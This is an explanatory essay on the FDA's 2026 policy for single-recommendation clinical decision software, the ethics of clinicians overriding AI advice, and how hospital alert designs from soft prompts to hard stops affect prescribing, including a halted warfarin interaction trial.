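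However, the number of items on the screen does not reliably show whether software is legally a device. The FDA's examples of software that is not a device include some that present only one item, such as a reminder that a diabetic patient is due a blood test, an alert advising a clinician to cancel a duplicate test, and a notice that a patient fits the approved use of a particular cancer drug.

### Three pairs of examples

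The FDA illustrates the new policy with examples of single-output tools that it would not regulate, and pairs each with a similar tool that it would. It does not say which criterion the regulated tools fail, but its general rules usually make the reason fairly clear.

The FDA would not regulate the software mentioned earlier that recommends one antibiotic from the patient's symptoms and recent history. It would regulate that software if the tool also diagnosed a bacterial infection by analysing spectroscopy data, which measure how a sample interacts with light. Such data are a signal, so the tool would fail Criterion 1. If an authorised laboratory device had already identified the bacterium, a tool could generally use that result as medical information.

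This example is hard to reconcile with the condition that only one option be appropriate. In the pneumonia case, amoxicillin, doxycycline and clarithromycin were all reasonable before the daughter mentioned the allergy. On a strict reading, an American tool that displayed "Start amoxicillin" for such a patient would not qualify for the policy, while a list of all three drugs could fall outside the device rules altogether. If the record already showed the near-fatal reaction to penicillin, however, amoxicillin would be ruled out and clarithromycin would mean stopping the patient's simvastatin, so a tool that displayed only doxycycline would have a much stronger case. The same software could therefore meet the condition for one patient but not for another. A looser reading, on which the best option for the patient is the only appropriate one, would avoid this problem but would also cover almost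 any single-recommendation tool.

The FDA would also not regulate software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for the hormone BNP. It would regulate the software if the inputs included genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation. It would also regulate the software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours, presumably because a clinician would have to act on that prediction at once.

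Gonzalez and Newberger note that this doesn't show how far ahead a prediction must look. Other examples help only slightly. The FDA accepts estimates of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. But the device examples in the Innolitics transcript include software that uses daily readings to predict when patients with heart failure will need hospital admission, and the transcript gives no time frame for that prediction. A developer whose tool predicts heart attacks over the next two weeks would have to guess or ask the FDA.

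Calling something the only appropriate option also makes more sense for a treatment than for a risk score, since a 12% risk of a heart attack does not specify what the doctor should do. Even so, the FDA seems to have used the new policy to release risk scores from the 2022 rule as well.

**Back pain.** In the third pair, software uses the history, symptom duration and documented findings of patients with chronic low back pain to recommend one pathway for each, such as conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon. The FDA would not regulate this software, but it would regulate software that recommends pathways for acute back pain caused by trauma or another emergency. A patient with chronic pain can usually wait while the doctor considers whether the advice makes sense, whereas a patient with a fractured spine may need treatment immediately.

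A tool that gives a ranked list can also be a device, for example if its advice is urgent or it uses unsuitable data. The sepsis tool that Sivaraman and colleagues tested advised on treatment over the next four hours, which is probably urgent enough to make it a device in all three of its formats. The FDA also says that any software that ranks possible diagnoses from an image is a device. In another FDA example, a ranked list of depression treatments fails Criterion 4 because the clinician cannot see the full studies behind it or which ones best match the patient.

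### Arguments over the two policies

Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) reports critics' complaint that the 2022 rule made developers "engineer artificial choice" into their tools even when clinical guidelines clearly pointed to one best path. In the version of the pneumonia case with the allergy on record, a developer who wanted to avoid device regulation would have had to list a second drug beside doxycycline, even if it was plainly worse. The doctor would then have had to read and reject it.

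Covington, a law firm, says that the FDA appeared to put significant weight on the plural "recommendations", and that many people thought this went beyond what Congress intended. Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician who now chairs the Senate health committee, accused the agency of having "disregarded" that intent, according to Medtech Insight's *CDS Final Guidance Draws More Criticism, This Time From Congress*. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb and others feared that developers of generative AI (models that produce text and other content) would limit what their products could do to avoid uncertainty over costly regulation.

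The 2022 rule had some merit. It never banned single recommendations, and a developer could offer one by going through the device process, in which the FDA could examine the evidence. That is a sensible precaution if clinicians are likely to follow a single answer without thinking, but the experiments on format give this premise only mixed support. Specialists who saw one recommendation in the sepsis experiment did no worse than those who saw several options, although people labelling hard photographs did worse with one wrong answer than with no help at all. The rule was a crude way to deal with automation bias because it sent every single-recommendation tool to the FDA and let many lists through.

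A different weakness of the 2026 policy is that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". Covington and the National Law Review article both point out that the agency also does not explain how to judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. In practice the developer makes that judgement first, and the FDA may never examine it. DLA Piper suggests that the agency may in return expect developers to keep clinical data that justify showing a single recommendation.

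The FDA comes closest to a definition in an example about diagnosis. It would leave alone software that shows several possible diagnoses or, when the alternatives are "highly improbable", just one. Such output closely resembles a prediction set, which contains a single answer when the model is confident. A developer could use the set's cutoff to document why the tool showed one diagnosis, but the FDA has not said how improbable the alternatives must be. The test is also hard to apply to treatment, where several drugs may all work.

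Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA had at times been too conservative about low-risk software, but question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety to some extent. They worry that software giving clinicians risk scores or likely diagnoses may harm patients if nobody has properly validated it. The FDA may not have reviewed such a tool, so a hospital buying one should not treat the lack of an FDA objection as evidence that its advice is sound.

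### Changes since January 2026

As of September 2026, the FDA still listed the January guidance as final. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Digital Health Screeners Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from April, would make the policy permanent by inserting "a recommendation (where only one option is clinically appropriate)" into Criterion 3. Single-recommendation tools that met this condition and the other criteria would then fall outside the definition of a device, and the FDA could no longer regulate them just by withdrawing its enforcement discretion. But the draft does not define "clinically appropriate" either, so the statute would have the same uncertainty.

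ECRI, a nonprofit patient safety organisation, responded to the bill with recommendations to Congress. It objected that makers of unregulated products have no duty to report problems, and stressed that decision support must be transparent to prevent automation bias, according to HIT Consultant's *ECRI Urges Congress to Strengthen Regulatory Transparency for Digital Health* (2026). In its report on reforming the FDA, the Senate health committee urged the agency to stay within clear statutory boundaries on decision support, according to the College of American Pathologists' *FDA Modernization Proposals Target AI Digital Tools*.

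In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it says is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency suggests that the difference between giving information and directing action may be a matter of degree, and that a chatbot may become more directive as a conversation goes on. A doctor might ask a chatbot about pneumonia, receive a summary of the guideline, and two questions later get the name of a single drug. A rule that depends on whether the software shows one option or several is hard to apply to a product like that.

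*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments on the subject. The agency's priorities for the 12 months from October 2026 include drafting guidance on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

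## The ethical case for letting clinicians override, and its limits

Most official guidance says doctors should be free to reject a tool's advice, a question that device law does not settle. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) quotes the World Health Organization, which wants clinicians to be able to override AI decisions, and the American Medical Association (AMA), which with few exceptions wants a human "capable of intervening or overriding". The paper objects that such documents leave open when a doctor should override. *Humanwashing* (2026) calls a typical definition of the "human in the loop" so vague as to be "practically meaningless". The four main arguments for override are more helpful because each supports it only in certain circumstances.

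### Facts missing from the record

1. A clinician sometimes knows something about the patient that is missing from the tool's data.
2. That fact can change which treatment is best.
3. So the clinician should be free to depart from the advice when it does.

The unrecorded penicillin reaction in the pneumonia case fits this exactly. Pozzi and colleagues invent a less clear-cut case, in which a 75-year-old has a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. The software recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker would rather give none and monitor the patient closely, because the patient looks stable and is worried about bleeding after bad experiences with these drugs.

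One reply is that the doctor should enter the missing fact and run the tool again. That would work for the penicillin allergy, and the corrected record would also protect the woman on her next admission. The argument therefore supports making the data easy to correct as much as it supports letting doctors reject the advice. Doctors still need to be able to override the tool when the software has no field for the fact or the patient cannot wait.

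The argument also doesn't support an override by a doctor who has the same facts as the tool but weighs them differently. "She looked ill" is a borderline case. Experienced doctors notice signs they cannot easily put into words, and Pozzi and colleagues count this trained "gut feeling" as valuable knowledge. But a doctor with no particular reason could write the same three words, so it is fair to ask what looked wrong, such as her colour, her breathing or the way she answered questions.

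### What the patient wants

1. Which treatment is best depends partly on what the patient wants from it.
2. A tool that gives one recommendation has already traded some aims against others, usually without asking the patient.
3. So the clinician must be able to depart from the recommendation when the patient's aims are different.

*Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2022) revisits a debate among ethicists about IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how long patients survived without disease. Someone with incurable cancer might prefer a few good months at home to a longer life on chemotherapy, but the ranking did not account for that. Showing a list of treatments, as Watson did, does not remove this problem, but a single recommendation makes it worse because the patient may never hear of the option that would have suited them. The urinary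 infection tool described earlier also has values built in, which are clinicians' preferences rather than the patient's.

Even if a recommendation is only advice, it affects where doctor and patient start when they discuss what to do. In The Hospitalist's *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, a hospital doctor named Patel describes opening a chart, seeing a sepsis alert, and wondering why the alert had appeared instead of what might be happening with the patient. Patel has also seen doctors start antibiotics because of an alert when the patient's condition did not clearly suggest infection.

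A better objection is that this argument justifies the doctor's freedom only as a means of protecting the patient's choice. Doctors can impose their own values as easily as software can. A tool that recorded the patient's goals before making a recommendation might serve the patient better than a doctor who never asked about them.

*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* argues that patients should be "epistemic partners", people whose knowledge counts, and should help interpret the tool's output as well as state their preferences. The pneumonia case supports this, although the patient's daughter supplied the decisive fact.

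### Who answers for the decision

1. It is unfair to hold people responsible for a decision they could not change.
2. Patients and hospitals hold the clinician responsible for the treatment.
3. So the clinician must be able to change it.

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that responsibility cannot pass to the tool, because software does not understand moral norms, act consciously or assume responsibility. If so, someone has to answer for the treatment, but it need not be the doctor. A hospital that forbade overrides could accept responsibility for the results, and so could the manufacturer. The argument shows that whoever has power over the treatment should also be responsible for it, but it does not show that this should be the doctor.

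Some philosophers also reject the first premise. Suppose a doctor reads the record and chooses amoxicillin, without learning that the software would have blocked any other drug. The doctor could not have prescribed anything else, yet seems as responsible as a doctor with a free choice. But real disputes are rarely like this, because the doctor who complains usually wanted to do something different.

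*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which concerns autonomous diagnostic software in sub-Saharan Africa, proposes banning any system whose clinical outcomes are "final and unreviewable", however well it performs. Under the proposal, a patient or clinician must be able to ask for a human professional's review before anyone acts on the output, and health institutions should check for this when they buy the software. Extending this right to patients improves on most guidance. But the requirement is hard to meet where doctors are scarce, and waiting a week for a review could do more harm than the error it might catch.

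### Reasons the patient can understand

1. Good care requires clinicians to give patients reasons for a diagnosis or treatment.
2. A clinician cannot give reasons for advice when its basis is hidden.
3. So the clinician must be free to reject such advice.

Patients need reasons in order to give informed consent. Reasons may also help them accept bad news or keep taking a drug that makes them feel sick.

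But doctors often use treatments without a full explanation of how they work. They prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although nobody knows exactly how it works, and they can still tell the patient that it has helped other people with the condition. Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, note that evidence-based medicine relies more on knowing what works than why. By that standard, a tool's proven record with similar patients is a reason to follow it. Funer and Wiesing add that an explanation can still help the doctor judge whether the advice suits a particular patient, for example by revealing that the patient belongs to a group for which the tool is unreliable.

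The strength of the argument therefore depends on the tool. A doctor using the Rotterdam antibiotic tool can point to the written guideline. With the INSPIRE prompt, the doctor can say that the patient's estimated risk of a resistant infection is low, but not how the model arrived at that estimate. If a tool displays only the name of a drug and nobody has tested whether the tool helps patients, the doctor has no reason to give the patient and has good grounds for not following the recommendation. The same standard applies to overrides, and a doctor who cites only a bad feeling has explained very little.

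### The case for following the tool

If a tool makes fewer mistakes than the doctor, patients do worse on average when the doctor's choice replaces the tool's. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, apply this reasoning to much of what doctors do, including diagnosis and prescribing, and reject the view that AI should only support physician-led care. In a passage that Medical Economics quotes, they write that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, having humans correct its errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They expect such systems to be ready for some medical work by 2030. The evidence comes almost entirely from written or simulated cases, and two of the four authors have commercial positions in autonomous care, as epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI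 collaboration?* (2026) notes.

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop" because medicine is about caring for people, and called it an art. That does not answer the argument against overrides, since a patient harmed by a mistaken override is no better off because a human made the mistake. Prasad, a physician, thinks it "absolutely possible" that AI alone will make some medical decisions better than a doctor with AI. Pozzi and colleagues reply that researchers often exaggerate AI's accuracy, and that treatment decisions rarely have one clearly right answer. Improvements in the models weaken only the first reply.

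According to Pozzi and colleagues, researchers have paid little attention to patients harmed when doctors overruled correct AI advice. Their example is a rollercoaster crash at the Alton Towers theme park in England, where five people were seriously injured after a human overruled the ride's computerised safety system.

*Epistemic authority and medical AI* argues that doctors ought to defer to AI only if medicine first decides that practical success matters more than understanding, which it describes as a true shift in clinical care. The lithium example suggests that the shift would be smaller than it sounds, at least for treatments. Legal duty is a separate question, and *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that a tool's statistical superiority alone cannot create a duty to adopt it.

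**When a better tool still needs overriding.** The argument from accuracy is correct about a doctor who overrides at every disagreement. It doesn't follow that a doctor should never override. Suppose that 100 patients each have two possible treatments, one right and one wrong. The tool picks the right one for 90 patients, and the doctor alone would pick it for 80:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
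|---|---|---|
| **Tool right** | 74 | 16 |
| **Tool wrong** | 6 | 4 |

The doctor and the tool disagree about 22 patients, and the tool is right about 16 of them. A doctor who overrides every time reduces the number of right decisions from 90 to 80. But if the doctor overrides in a share p of the six cases where the doctor is right, and a share q of the 16 where the tool is right, the number of right decisions is

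90 + 6p − 16q

Overriding the tool would correct an error in six cases and cause one in 16. Overrides therefore help if the doctor's override rate in the six cases is more than about 2.7 times the rate in the 16. A doctor who overrides in 90% of the six and 20% of the 16 makes 92.2 right decisions on average, compared with 90 for the tool alone. With rates of 60% and 40%, the average falls to 87.2.

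So the dispute is largely about whether doctors can tell when they are right. They can when they learn of an unrecorded allergy, but a vague preference for another drug is a much less reliable guide. Doctors also have to override more selectively as tools improve. Suppose the tool is right for 96 patients, including 18 for whom the doctor is wrong, and the doctor alone is right for only two. Overriding would then correct more decisions than it spoiled only if the doctor's override rate when the doctor alone is right (p) were more than nine times the rate when the tool alone is right (q).

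Fairness is another reason to follow the tool. Two similar patients with pneumonia may come in on successive nights and receive different drugs because different doctors are on duty. If one drug is better, one patient gets worse treatment by chance. Brodkin, who answers Patel in the same article in The Hospitalist, recalls that recognising a deteriorating patient often depended on how vigilant the clinician was, and argues that decision support makes recognition more consistent.

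Treating two patients differently is fair when they differ in a way that matters, as when one gets amoxicillin and another, who is allergic to penicillin, gets doxycycline. Consistency can also be unfair. If the data behind a tool include few people from some group, the tool may make the same mistake with everyone in that group, whereas different doctors would probably not all make the same one.

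### Freedom for the patient's benefit

Opponents of override also argue that a doctor's professional freedom has no value apart from the patient's good. Funer and Wiesing accept this and defend override anyway. They focus on the freedom to judge which treatment to propose, and set aside freedom of conscience, such as refusing to perform an abortion, because decision support does not affect it. They argue that patients may choose irrationally, but a doctor has no "right to arbitrariness". Doctors have discretion because general rules cannot cover every patient's circumstances, and it is legitimate to limit that discretion if something else serves patients better.

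Funer and Wiesing's defence of override rests on the tools' present limitations, such as biased data and correlations that nobody has checked for plausibility, so it may stop applying to some decisions as the tools improve. This is a strength, because an argument for override that held no matter how good the tools became would put the doctor's status before the patient's health.

They also distinguish ignoring a tool from disagreeing with it. Doctors have no right to ignore a tool if using it demonstrably benefits patients, but they have a right, and sometimes a duty, to reject a recommendation if there are arguments that it isn't the best one for the patient. On this view, a doctor who dismisses such a tool's recommendation without reading it is at fault even if the prescription turns out well.

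Funer and Wiesing set three conditions for this freedom to be real. One is information, which means that somebody must have evaluated the tool and the data behind it, and the doctor must know enough to judge how well a recommendation applies to the patient. The doctor does not have to understand every step of the calculation.

Doctors also need the competence to weigh the tool's advice against guidelines and their own judgement, and to explain the result to the patient. Funer and Wiesing cite a list of useful skills that includes knowing which task the tool is meant for, understanding how its accuracy depends on input quality, and noticing how it affects a doctor's own abilities.

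The last condition is voluntariness, which means that doctors must be able to depart from the advice in justified cases. An employer violates this condition by ordering them to follow the advice for financial reasons, but short staffing, payment incentives or fear of being sued may also violate it. Funer and Wiesing note that a person who disagrees with an AI recommendation often has to produce more and better evidence than went into the recommendation.

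In the calculation above, information and competence help a doctor distinguish the six patients from the 16, while pressure to comply lowers p. A hospital can allow overrides in its policy and still fail on all three conditions. A doctor with 40 patients overnight, no training in the tool and a manager who questions every departure has a right to override that they can't use in practice. Funer and Wiesing warn against systems that require doctors to review advice they aren't able to assess. Doctors in such a system take the blame for mistakes they can't prevent.

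### Asking another doctor

Two doctors who disagree about a patient can compare reasons, and often one persuades the other. Philosophers call it a peer disagreement when equally competent people with the same evidence reach different conclusions. On one prominent view, each person should then become less confident. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, some clinicians who look for melanoma compared consulting AI to asking a more expert colleague, and others to asking a peer or a "less expert colleague".

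Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that a diagnostic AI is not a peer, because it cannot give reasons as a colleague would or change its view in response to the doctor's. They imagine a colleague with an excellent record who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before explaining it. They think the doctor could not simply adopt that diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer share responsibility for it, but that dismissing it without justification would also be wrong. The comparison is somewhat weaker for language models, because a doctor can argue with them, although the reasons they give may not be what produced their answers.

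Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which another physician must give a second opinion if the AI's diagnosis contradicts the doctor's. If the two diagnoses agree, no further step is necessary. Germany already requires a second expert's opinion in breast cancer screening. Under the rule, a hospital could use AI for that check and call in another person only when the AI and the first doctor disagreed.

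The check is only meaningful if the doctor reaches a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) expect some doctors to look at the AI's answer first and work backwards to a diagnosis that fits it. They suggest software that only responds to a diagnosis the doctor has already made, and an appeal to professional ethics. They would also drop the rule where no doctors are available and laypeople can use the AI, because the need for care there outweighs the concern about responsibility. This exception is hard to reconcile with the demand in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* that human review be possible everywhere.

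Luxton (2022), in *AI decision-support*, notes that the proposal to seek another doctor's opinion when the physician and the AI disagree keeps the physician in charge. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, criticize its assumption that agreement needs no justification. A doctor and an AI system can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. Jongsma and Sand conclude that, to be consistent, the proposal would also have to require another opinion when the doctor and the AI agree, which would make diagnosis slower than it was without AI.

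That conclusion goes too far. In the example of 100 patients, the doctor and the tool agree about 78 and are wrong about four of those, or roughly one in 20. They disagree about the other 22, and a doctor who always insisted on their own answer would be wrong about 16 of them. A second doctor with limited time should therefore start with the 22. But Jongsma and Sand are right that the rule would miss the four mistakes the doctor and the tool share, and agreement would be much weaker evidence if the doctor had seen the tool's answer first.

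The second opinion may also fail to improve the results. If the second doctor chose correctly for 80% of the 22 patients, 17.6 of them would get the right treatment, slightly more than the 16 who would get it if everyone followed the tool. At 70%, only 15.4 would, and the extra work would have made things worse. Disputed cases are likely to be difficult, so the lower accuracy is quite possible.

Pozzi and colleagues add that a second opinion can delay urgent treatment, and that the second doctor may propose yet another option. They would first ask whether the disagreement is about the evidence, the weight each piece of evidence deserves, or what matters to the patient. This suggests that a doctor who knows a fact the tool lacks can usually act on it without help, that a colleague is most useful when the dispute is about how to weigh the evidence, and that the patient is the person to ask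 when it is about values.

Dr Parker could also compromise by prescribing a short course of blood thinners, which is less than the software recommended but more than she had planned.

Kempt and Nagel intend the rule for AI opinions that "deviate too far" from the doctor's. A hospital using ranked lists would therefore have to decide whether a doctor's preference for the second item is enough of a disagreement to call in a colleague.

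### When an override is wrong

The arguments that survive these objections justify an override because it is likely to help the patient or because the patient has chosen it. They don't justify an override for the doctor's convenience, so a doctor may not reject a better antibiotic just to avoid looking up an unfamiliar dose. The patient's convenience can justify one, since a once-daily tablet that she remembers to take may do her more good than a stronger drug that she forgets.

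A doctor who gives a homeless man an inferior single injection, assuming he will not finish a course of tablets, has relied on a stereotype rather than a fact about the patient. The doctor could have settled the matter by asking him.

A doctor also may not override a suitable recommendation that the patient wants to follow after learning the alternatives. But patients have more power to refuse treatment than to demand it. The woman with pneumonia can't oblige the doctor to give her amoxicillin despite her allergy. She can refuse any antibiotic, though, and the doctor may not then give it to her even if the tool recommends it.

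Antibiotics also affect people other than the patient, because using extended-spectrum drugs encourages resistant bacteria that can spread. Funer and Wiesing accept that the fair use of scarce resources can justify limiting a doctor's freedom, but they leave the question aside. It is too important to ignore for antibiotics, and a doctor should need a stronger reason to override the recommendation in favour of a broader drug than in favour of a narrower one.

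The duty to explain an override grows with the harm a mistake could cause. Writing a sentence in the notes or phoning a colleague takes about the same time in every case, but the harm it might prevent varies widely. Either step is worth taking when the chance of catching a mistake, multiplied by the harm the mistake would cause, exceeds the harm from the delay. For a choice between two equally suitable drugs, a few words are enough. If a mistake could kill the patient, the doctor should explain the decision in detail and consult a colleague if there is time. In an emergency, the explanation can come afterwards. Jongsma and Sand's point about agreement means that the same duty applies to accepting advice when the stakes are high.

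These limits give fairly clear answers in the pneumonia case, where the tool recommends amoxicillin. The woman is allergic to penicillin only in the first row.

| What the doctor prescribes | Reason | Is the override justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Doxycycline | A near-fatal reaction to penicillin | Yes, and the doctor has a duty to override and to record the allergy |
| Amoxicillin plus clarithromycin, with simvastatin stopped | Signs of an atypical organism | Yes, if the doctor notes the signs |
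| Doxycycline | Amoxicillin gave the patient severe diarrhoea last year, and she would rather avoid it | Yes, because both drugs are suitable and she has made an informed choice |
| An extended-spectrum drug | She "looked ill" | Not without a more specific reason, and preferably a colleague's opinion |
| Doxycycline | The doctor always prescribes it | No, although the harm is probably small |

A doctor whose only reason for overriding a tool is habit should follow it if it has a good record with similar patients. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* raises the question of whether experts may overturn the judgement of an AI system that is more accurate than they are, and recommends that academic societies lead the writing of guidelines on when they may. A guideline for pneumonia could start by allowing overrides for allergies, interactions with the patient's other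 drugs, and the patient's refusal. It would be much harder to agree on whether to allow them for a doctor's unexplained sense that a patient is getting worse.

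## Deciding how hard it should be to override

Once a hospital knows which overrides it would accept, it has to decide how much effort an override should require. A tired doctor may dismiss an important warning if overriding it takes no effort, but requiring too much effort can delay treatment, as when a doctor who has just learned of a penicillin allergy has to find a pharmacist before treating the patient.

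### From silent dismissal to a hard stop

Suppose that the tool in the pneumonia case recommends amoxicillin and the doctor orders doxycycline. The software could respond in five ways, from the easiest to get past to the hardest:

1. **Silent dismissal.** The advice stays at the side of the screen and the order goes through.
2. **One click.** A window opens and the doctor closes it.
3. **A stated reason.** The window stays open until the doctor picks or types a reason.
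4. **A colleague's agreement.** The order waits until a pharmacist or senior doctor releases it.
5. **An outright block.** Nobody can place the order through the software.

An alert is a soft stop if clinicians can override it with one click or by giving a reason, and a hard stop if they need a colleague's agreement or can't override it at all. Published studies don't all use the terms this way. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, a hard stop is any alert that prescribers must respond to before moving on, which would include a simple request for a reason. Anyone comparing results has to check what each alert required clinicians to do.

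Advice that a doctor can dismiss silently takes no time to override, but it prevents a mistake only if the doctor happens to look at it. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, four of which used passive displays of this kind. All four reported better prescribing, though none was a randomised trial. A hospital's log may not show when a passive display has failed.

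A single click takes two to four seconds, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019), which covers 1.2 million pop-up alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. The median clinician spent 49 seconds a month on hospital alerts. The busiest 5% saw an average of 169 alerts a month and spent about 13 minutes on them. The researchers think the interruptions wear clinicians down more than the lost time does. They left out drug interaction alerts because they could not time them accurately.

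An alert that can be dismissed with one click can catch a slip that the doctor would correct if reminded, but it fails when dismissing alerts becomes a habit. At Duke, clinicians closed more than a quarter of hospital alerts in under two seconds, probably too fast to have read them. But a fast click doesn't prove that the doctor ignored the warning, since some doctors evidently close the alert and then change the prescription. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) describes three studies that measured acceptance in two ways. Acceptance rates based only on the buttons clinicians pressed inside the alert were 18%, 26% and 40%. They rose to 47%, 41% and 66% when researchers also searched patients' charts for later changes.

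Giving a reason took six to seven seconds at Duke, and clinicians get quicker with practice. When a new alert there asked them to explain a patient's uncontrolled blood pressure, the median time fell from ten seconds in the first two months to six from the third month on. In Hussain and colleagues' review of 39 articles, requiring a reason did not appear to raise acceptance, even though it ought to make doctors think again. The reasons may also be untrue. In one study that they cite, prescribers often dismissed a warning by saying they would monitor the patient, but the researchers found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of those cases. The main benefit of requiring a reason may be the record it leaves. If a doctor enters "Throat swelled after penicillin, per daughter", the next doctor can see the risk and reviewers can judge the reason for the override.

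Requiring a colleague's agreement adds a few minutes if a pharmacist answers the phone, and much longer if nobody does. Unlike a click or a typed reason, it can stop a doctor who is confident and wrong. It fails when no colleague is free, when the colleague approves the order without looking, or when the doctor gives up on a drug the patient needed. Matching alerts to clinical roles can provide some of the benefit without delaying the order. For example, a hospital can send advice about antibiotics or kidney dosing to pharmacists, who can then talk to the prescriber. Role matching was the only design that seemed to raise acceptance in Hussain and colleagues' review.

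An outright block does no harm when the order was a mistake, and it stops nearly all such orders. It fails when a patient is an exception that the people who wrote the rule did not foresee, or when clinicians find a way around the software.

### A trial that an ethics board stopped

Patients who take both the anti-clotting drug warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. In a Penn Medicine press release, the physician Brian Strom calls this one of the "very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter."

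*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of a block on the combination. Strom led the trial and published it in 2010 with Schinnar and five other colleagues. They randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. About 95% were resident physicians (doctors in training). In the control group, a pharmacist phoned any clinician who ordered the two drugs together, which was already the usual practice. In the other group, the software blocked the second order and displayed a message saying that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic.

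Clinicians could get past this message by phoning the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. They used the *Pneumocystis* exception, which did not involve a pharmacist, for only seven alerts. The researchers called the design a "nearly hard stop".

An alert counted as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians did not reorder after 111 of 194 nearly hard-stop alerts (57%), compared with 20 of the 148 occasions (13.5%) when the software would have shown an alert in the control group. Reordering was therefore about half as common with the nearly hard stop (43%) as in the control group (86.5%). The effect was largest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end.

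The university's ethics board stopped the planned seven-month trial after six months because four patients in the nearly-hard-stop group had not received a drug they needed on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two received their warfarin one day and three days late. The researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. But the alerts in this group involved only 52 patients, so the block had disrupted treatment for about one in 13. The board had at first doubted whether the trial was ethical because the block seemed so certain to work that withholding it from the control group looked wrong.

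It is hard to say whether the board was right to stop the trial. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that the trial could not show whether the benefits outweighed the harms, since that would have required checking how many patients bled after taking both drugs. The wording of the message may also have caused some of the delays. Doctors ordering warfarin saw an instruction to discontinue the antibiotic, but no suggested replacement. A message that named a suitable antibiotic might have prevented as many dangerous combinations with fewer delays.

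By the time of the press release, the hospitals were relying on phone calls from pharmacists. Penn Medicine said about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for a good reason such as HIV.

### Reviews of hard stops

*Efficacy and Unintended Consequences of Hard-stop Alerts in Electronic Health Record Systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) covers 32 articles on hard stops, most of which reported an improvement in what the researchers measured. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* lists results including fewer blood clots in injured patients, fewer allergic reactions to drugs and fewer unnecessary scans for back pain.

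Four of the studies compared hard stops with soft stops, and three of them favoured hard stops. In the fourth, which tested reminders to renew orders for restraining patients, both kinds of stop worked better than no alert, and neither worked better than the other. None of the studies compared how often the two kinds of stop led to adverse events. Hospitals most need this comparison, because the trial in Philadelphia ended over its side effects even though it changed prescribing as intended.

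The review also shows how clinicians get around hard stops they dislike. Of the ten studies that reported on users' experiences, three found poor acceptance. In one, doctors had to record the aim of chemotherapy in a note template, so they avoided the template. In another, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false values to stay below the threshold that triggered the stop. In the third, many clinicians took the fastest route through a compulsory pain assessment even when this left contradictory notes. False data can do more damage than an open override because other clinicians and the tool rely on the record.

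Hard stops were better accepted where the hospital had involved users, redesigned the alerts several times and responded quickly to complaints. *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023), from ISMP, an American organisation that works to prevent medication errors, likewise recommends that physicians and pharmacists help decide whether to introduce a hard stop. One study suggested that its hard stops were well accepted because they were rare.

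Newer reviews have not settled how hard stops affect patients. Bell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies, 58 of which reported better prescribing after some kind of alert, but they did not analyse hard stops separately. The benefit was more common in studies without randomisation (50 of 56) than in randomised trials (eight of 13), which suggests that weaker designs exaggerate it. Only 11 studies reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found an improvement. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care* reports favourable results in only 12 of 28 studies of alerts meant to discourage unnecessary tests and treatments in primary care.

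Hospitals often worry that too many stops will cause alert fatigue, in which clinicians dismiss alerts because they see so many irrelevant ones. Ray and Wilson (2026) found that researchers frequently blame alert fatigue for poor results but rarely say clearly how to identify it. A hospital therefore can't look up a safe number of alerts per shift, and has to track its own response times and acceptance rates after each new alert.

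### Bedside programs that nurses may decline

In some intensive care units, clinicians follow nearly all of the advice from insulin-dosing programs, even though the programs don't block overrides. A nurse enters the patient's latest glucose reading, and the program displays a new insulin rate and the time of the next measurement. The nurse can decline the instruction and set another rate.

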